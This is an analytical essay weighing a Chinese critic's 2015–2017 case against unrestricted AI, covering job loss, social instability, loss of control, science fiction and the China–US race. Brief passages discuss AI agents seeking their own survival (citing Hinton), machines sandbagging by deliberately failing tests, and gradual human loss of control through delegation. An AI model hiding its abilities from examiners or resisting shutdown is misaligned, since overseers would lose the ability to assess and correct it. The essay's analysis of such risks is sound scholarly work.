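Jiang did not say in 2017 who should have the power to stop a technology. His most concrete advice was that local governments might consider factory robots where they improved production technology, but should not encourage them merely to cut costs. Yu Hai came closer to an answer by saying that existing political institutions, consultation and law should restrain AI, but he didn't say which institution should make the final decision.

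Governments also gain from advancing technology. Local officials may want robots for the sake of growth, and in the dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted fewer limits than the company did. Regulators can also repeat the mistakes they set out to correct. Zhang Yuehong, a former editor-in-chief of Zhejiang University's English-language journal, objected when two Chinese ministries, trying to reform research assessment, pointed to an official list of approved domestic journals. Zhang asked whether this created a "domestic SCI", a reference to the citation index that Garfield's company sold, and noted that the selection had relied in good part on impact factors. If people who gain from a technology are badly placed to decide when to stop, that applies to ministries as much as to laboratories, and Jiang offers no way to choose a regulator that doesn't stand to gain.

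## The case against unrestricted AI

Between 2015 and 2017, Jiang gave several reasons to stop AI. Most of them would hold even if nobody believed in scientism, because they depend on what machines can do, what happens to people without work, and how rival states behave.

### Raising a tiger

At the Wenhui debate, Jiang applied to AI a Chinese idiom warning that whoever raises a tiger invites disaster. He complained that people reassure themselves that the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more logical to consider the danger first and then decide whether to raise the tiger at all. Wei Hui replied that feasibility comes first while risks are small or controllable.

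Wei's reply is sensible for dangers that grow slowly and in plain view. A city can let a few driverless cars onto its roads, count the accidents and withdraw the cars if there are too many. The reply is much weaker if a danger can become uncontrollable before anyone notices it, as Jiang had suggested two years earlier. Liu Liyuan (2015), in *人工智能是人类的"终结者"吗？* ("Is AI Humanity's 'Terminator'?"), quotes him as saying that people might not recognise such a change when it came, and that it might be too late once the signs were obvious. The two men mainly disagree about whether people will have enough warning to act.

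The tiger cub comparison also assumes that people know what AI will become. People are wary of tiger cubs because they have seen grown tigers, but nobody in 2017 had seen a fully developed AI. A translation program and a factory arm may develop into very different things, and a society that rejects every system that might become dangerous will lose many useful, harmless ones. Jiang could answer that their benefits don't justify even a small chance of extinction. That answer is reasonable for systems that could plausibly cause extinction, but weak for translation programs.

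Jiang's argument against unrestricted AI doesn't depend on his critique of scientism, because someone who thinks science is the only source of knowledge can still refuse to build something dangerous. But the critique does affect who has the burden of proof. A person who assumes that scientific progress is good will let research continue until an opponent proves it dangerous. Jiang rejects that assumption, so he can ask researchers to show that their work is safe enough before they start.

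### If ninety jobs in a hundred go

Jiang noticed that AI experts make two claims about jobs that are hard to reconcile. When the public worries about unemployment, the experts answer that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. They also say that AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs. Jiang asked whether that 90 per cent included the new jobs.

Suppose a town has 100 jobs, machines take 90 of them, and 50 new ones appear. If people keep all the new jobs, they have 60. If machines take 90 per cent of the new jobs too, people keep only five of them and have 15 jobs in all. The town would have to create a total of 900 new jobs to get back to 100, because people would keep only one in ten.

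Jiang didn't say which experts had given the 90 per cent figure, and Wei, the expert beside him, was more cautious. In his lecture, as Wenhui Daily printed it, Wei cited a forecast by the physicist Stephen Hawking that machines would replace half of 750 occupations within twenty years. He added that people seriously underestimated the complexity of jobs such as driving a taxi or guiding tourists. If machines take half the jobs, the same town keeps 50 of its 100, and 50 new ones bring the total to 100 if machines take none of them, or to 75 if machines take half. Employers also won't always use a machine that can do a job, since a human may be cheaper or customers may prefer one. Jiang's question shows that the usual reassurance is incomplete, but it could still turn out to be true.

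A personnel manager in the audience said robotic arms had already helped cut one workshop at her company's solar-panel plant in Hangzhou from more than 300 workers to 80. Efficiency had risen, she said, but the remaining workers were less meticulous than those of twenty or thirty years before and often missed faults. Wei considered such changes a pain that industry had to bear, and pointed out that many factories couldn't find enough workers around the Spring Festival, when migrants go home. A robot that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work, so a smaller workforce doesn't by itself mean more unemployment.

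Much of the testimony from 2026 has the same limitation. In a forum printed as *现实的引力与想象的边界*, Mi Lei, Liu Cixin, Zhou Hongyi and colleagues (2026) discussed whether AI would make humans obsolete. Mi, a technology investor, said it had already replaced a lot of work and was beginning to replace that of scientists. Huang Tiejun told 智东西 in June that robots might match humans at everyday work within two or three years, if engineers could solve problems with energy use and the machines' grasp of physics. In July Yin Qi, chairman of the AI company StepFun, said AI could now work alone for tens of hours and would give one person the abilities of a team, according to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言：AI还"比较弱小且不可靠"* (2026).

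All three men build or fund AI. Their statements support Jiang's premise that machines can take over a great deal of work, but none of the men says how many people have lost their jobs. An employer whose engineers can each do the work of ten may dismiss nine in ten of them or take on ten times as much work.

### From unemployment to instability

Jiang went further in 2017, saying that widespread unemployment would necessarily make society irreversibly unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. His explanation to the Hangzhou manager focused more on idleness than poverty. He said that people without work might live more comfortably or create things, as some expect, but they might also spend their unlimited time growing more discontented.

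Retired people are a counterexample. They have plenty of time but seldom threaten public order, presumably because they have an income and never expected to keep working. If so, the danger comes from how a society treats people without work, and pensions or a shorter working week might reduce it. Jiang asked whether existing institutions and morals could cope and urged people to prepare early, which would make little sense if instability were certain.

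The historical evidence for the word "irreversible" is mixed. Governments had put down most of the European revolutions of 1848 by the end of 1849, but the revolution of 1917 changed Russia for most of a century. In the early 1930s, around a quarter of American workers and an even larger share of German workers had no job, but only Germany's democracy collapsed. China's state firms laid off tens of millions of workers around 2000, which led to many protests but did not bring down the political order.

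But jobs did eventually return after those slumps. If machines can also do the new jobs, as Jiang feared, unemployment could be permanent, and the 1930s would be a poor guide. People whose labour nobody needs can't strike, so they might find it harder to win the pensions that would prevent unrest. Jiang's forecast is therefore possible, but he didn't show that it was inevitable. He also didn't explain how social unrest would lead to machines destroying humanity.

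One can accept the jobs argument without accepting a critique of scientism or fearing that machines will escape control. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, made a similar argument in the *New York Times* two weeks before the debate. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (*Science & Technology Review*, 2017) reported his view that the greatest threats from AI were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI* quotes Lee as writing that questions about machines controlling humans concerned situations that "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever".

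Jiang also told the manager that lost jobs could mean a loss of human worth, and his wider criticism does matter here. In *AI时代的数智治理*, an essay on governing AI, Chen Yun borrows the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between asking whether a goal is right and asking only how to reach it efficiently. The manager's figures showed that the plant had become more efficient, but not whether the work had been good for the 220 or so people who used to do it.

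### Losing control of the machines

In Liu Liyuan's article, Jiang rejected the idea that a machine built to imitate humans could never surpass them. He said there is no theorem that a creation can't exceed its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He reported forecasts that strong AI, roughly equal to a human, might be decades away, and that superintelligence would follow two to thirty years later. He thought that if humans lost control, the loss would begin with strong AI and be complete with superintelligence.

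The comparison with children shows only that a creation can surpass its maker. Li Jie, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, objected in the same article that a program learns within limits its programmers set and can improve only in the field they choose. Jiang gave the example of a chess program on his own computer, which learned from experts' games online until he was winning fewer than one game in five. He then found a Ming dynasty opening that was missing from its database and began to win 70 per cent of games. A programmer could write a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. Jiang would be frightened if a program came up with such a rule by itself, though he admitted that there was hardly any evidence of this.

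Li's objection is much less convincing now. Huang said in 2026 that large language models already had some generality, and their developers do not limit their improvement to a single field. But a general program can still do what people tell it, so Jiang also needs a reason to think that it would resist control.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI agents "will want to do two things": survive, and achieve the goals people assign to them (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). Pursuing a goal can lead an agent to protect its own survival, since a machine can't finish a task once it is switched off. This explanation of why an AI might try to survive requires no consciousness or malice, and it is better than anything Jiang said in 2015 or 2017. It doesn't establish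 how strong the tendency will be or whether engineers can remove it.

Huang is calmer and thinks humans and AI may coexist rationally, because AI needs electricity and humans need food. But power stations and farms both take up land, and humans have wiped out many species that didn't compete with them for food. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machine learning, told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that people who fear AI have reasons to exaggerate its importance. He called present systems fairly weak and unreliable, though very useful. Sutton may be right about some people's motives, but the systems' unreliability is not very reassuring if they are useful enough for people to depend on them.

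At the March forum, the novelist Liu Cixin described how people could lose control of AI without a rebellion. He said that people would first hand over repetitive and less important work, and that AI might then move into more important decisions until it had taken over a large part of what humans do. Each step could be convenient and seem harmless. Jiang's tiger metaphor fits this process poorly, because AI might never attack.

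When an aerospace worker asked Jiang whether humans and machines might evolve together, he replied that anyone joined to a machine could have their thoughts manipulated. People know who they are through their memories, he said, so someone with implanted memories might no longer know. He called the merger of humans and machines perhaps just a gentle way of eliminating us. This is an objection to memory implants, which a society could forbid without stopping the rest of AI.

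### The machine that fails on purpose

Jiang's most original point was that machines might deliberately fail the Turing test. He first made it in 2015, when he imagined rebellious machines agreeing to do this so as not to alarm anyone. AI researchers now use the word "sandbagging" for deliberately poor performance on a test.

Suppose an examiner thinks a machine is nine times as likely to be weak as to be strong and hiding its strength. If the machine fails the test, the odds should stay at nine to one, because both kinds of machine would have failed. The failure therefore gives the examiner no reassurance that the machine isn't hiding its strength.

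But failing a test is not evidence of a conspiracy either. If passing is taken as proof that a machine is powerful and failing as proof that it is deceitful, no result could count in its favour. Examiners need other evidence, such as studies of a system's internal workings or checks on whether it does better when it has no reason to hide its abilities. Jiang's argument supports better tests, and it supports a ban only if no test could be good enough.

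### Science fiction as evidence

Many of Jiang's examples came from fiction. He used the film *Lucy*, in which a woman's mental powers grow explosively, to illustrate the leap to superintelligence. He cited the series *Person of Interest* for the idea that an AI on the internet could order parts and have them assembled even if it had no robot body. He and Mu Yunqiu had also translated a selection of stories published in *Nature*. About ten of them involved AI, and Liu Liyuan writes that most of these had absurd endings and a note of anxiety.

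Xu Yingjin (2022), a philosopher at Fudan, explains in *阐释的偏差* ("Deviations of Interpretation") why such stories may mislead people, though he does not mention Jiang. He argues that films need characters audiences can care about, while the mathematics of AI is almost impossible to film. Directors therefore turn AI into a person, and viewers readily attribute a mind to anything that looks human. He identifies three resulting mistakes: that AI normally has a human body, that it has an all-seeing view of the world from which it can oppress people, and that it easily talks and sympathises with them.

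His best example of the second mistake comes from *I, Robot*, in which a central computer decides to kill some humans to protect the rest. Xu Yingjin reconstructs its reasoning as dividing the world's resources among a growing number of consumers. The computer overlooks that people also produce things, that ageing populations may shrink, and that humanity consists of nations and families with different interests. He concludes that great computing power does not provide knowledge of everything.

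This is a good criticism of the film, but it is less reassuring than he intends. A computer that reasoned so crudely would be wrong about resources but still dangerous if it controlled weapons. Jiang also avoids the first mistake, since he said explicitly that an AI could do harm without a robot body. As for the third, Xu Yingjin wrote in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, that existing technology could hardly produce software that conversed as freely as the AI in the film *Her*.

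Jiang's own account of science fiction further weakens his argument. He said that Western writers and researchers seemed to have an unwritten understanding that fiction was for questioning research and imagining its bad consequences. If so, a run of unhappy endings reflects what editors and readers expect from a story, and is very weak evidence of how AI is likely to turn out. Stories can still suggest a chain of events that nobody had considered, and engineers can then check each step. For example, an AI that orders its own parts needs money, an account and a supplier, all of which someone can investigate.

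Jiang's critique of scientism supports his case against unrestricted AI, because someone who accepts only experimental results as knowledge will give little weight to novels. When Lin Longnian told the audience that science replaces philosophy wherever it can test an answer, Jiang disagreed. He cited Hawking's late view that people know the world only through pictures or models of it, and said that speculation about the unknown is neither right nor wrong. This defends the freedom to speculate but weakens speculation's value as a warning. The claim that machines will escape human control is a prediction, and it can be wrong.

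### If China stops

Lin answered the proposal to prevent AI's development with the race argument. He said that if China did not develop AI, American and British scientists would still speed up their research, and a country that stopped would return to China's position a century earlier, when it was backward and foreign powers beat it. This argument does not assume that science is good or always correct, so someone who rejects scientism could also make it.

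Jiang conceded the main point, that "if we don't do it, others will," and cited Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt to warn that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb. Jiang said that late in life Einstein signed a declaration calling for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, because he had realised that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had supported it only out of necessity.

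The full history is less favourable to the race argument. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, left in 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but the Manhattan Project continued and the United States used the weapon on Japan. So a mistake about a rival can start a race, and the race may continue after someone discovers the mistake.

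A small calculation shows where the argument is strong. Suppose two countries each get 3 points for developing AI alone, 2 if both stop, 1 if both develop it and 0 for stopping alone. Each country gains a point by developing AI, whatever the other does. Both therefore develop it and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each if both had stopped.

Lin remarked that humans and AI each had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the other. If any AI development carries this risk, whether by one country or both, and extinction is worth 0, then developing alone is now worth 1.5 points on average and developing together 0.5, while stopping together is still worth 2. A country that expects its rival to develop AI should still do the same, because 0.5 is more than 0. But a country that can trust its rival to stop should stop too, because 2 is more than 1.5. The points are invented, but on Lin's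 own odds the race argument becomes a reason to seek an agreement that each side can check.

### The exception for AI

The concession is consistent with Jiang's book, which places AI among work that is contested but now unavoidable. His example was military AI, which he said Americans were keenest on, and he compared it to developing the atomic bomb. If China developed military AI, he said, it should do so in the same spirit as its programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

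This is hard to reconcile with stopping technologies at the source. Minutes earlier, he had answered Lin's remark about extinction by asking why anyone would develop AI now, and had said that some technologies must be stopped before they develop. If the rule applies only to unnecessary research, AI is exempt, and his later question about why anyone would raise the tiger already has an answer, which is that others are developing AI too.

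By "now", Jiang could mean that China has to develop AI while its rivals do, but should work for a general ban, as he thought Einstein had done. This reading may make his argument somewhat more consistent. China took roughly this position on nuclear weapons in 1964, when it tested its first atomic bomb, promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for their complete abolition. But building first and prohibiting later is the opposite of stopping at the source, and China and several other states still have nuclear weapons.

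The exception for military AI is especially awkward, because a machine that escapes control is more dangerous if it has weapons. Xu Yingjin thinks people exaggerate this danger. He argues that humans would still choose the range and possible targets of a drone that fires automatically, and he finds it hard to imagine any organisation wanting a weapon completely beyond human control. But an army could end up with one unintentionally if commanders who fear a faster enemy remove human checks one at a time to save seconds. Armies also have reasons to use AI every day for surveillance and planning, unlike nuclear weapons, which can deter an enemy while they sit unused.

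The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the premise that the development is unavoidable. In an interview published in Chinese, *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (数智奔流, 2026), he says that humans are still in control in 2026 and that promoters of AI who call its course inevitable are reducing their own responsibility. This criticism applies less to Jiang, who was not promoting AI, but his classification gave its promoters the same excuse.

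An agreement would be the obvious way out, and some people have sought one. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) argues that the two rival countries share a strong interest in AI safety, and proposes joint risk assessments, cooperation against malicious users and more academic exchange. According to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from an international meeting of AI scientists, asked governments and researchers to keep AI under human control. These proposals would make AI development safer without stopping it.

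Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, explains why even a limited agreement is difficult. The dangers of nuclear weapons are measurable, but governments and companies disagree about AI's main danger, and each prefers a definition that suits its own strengths. The United States talks about the most advanced models, Europe about ethics, and China about safety as a global public good. Dong would let different systems of regulation compete and learn from one another. That might work for privacy or labelling, where one country's mistake mostly harms its own citizens, but it would not be enough for a technology that could kill everyone, because the country with the weakest rules could build it.
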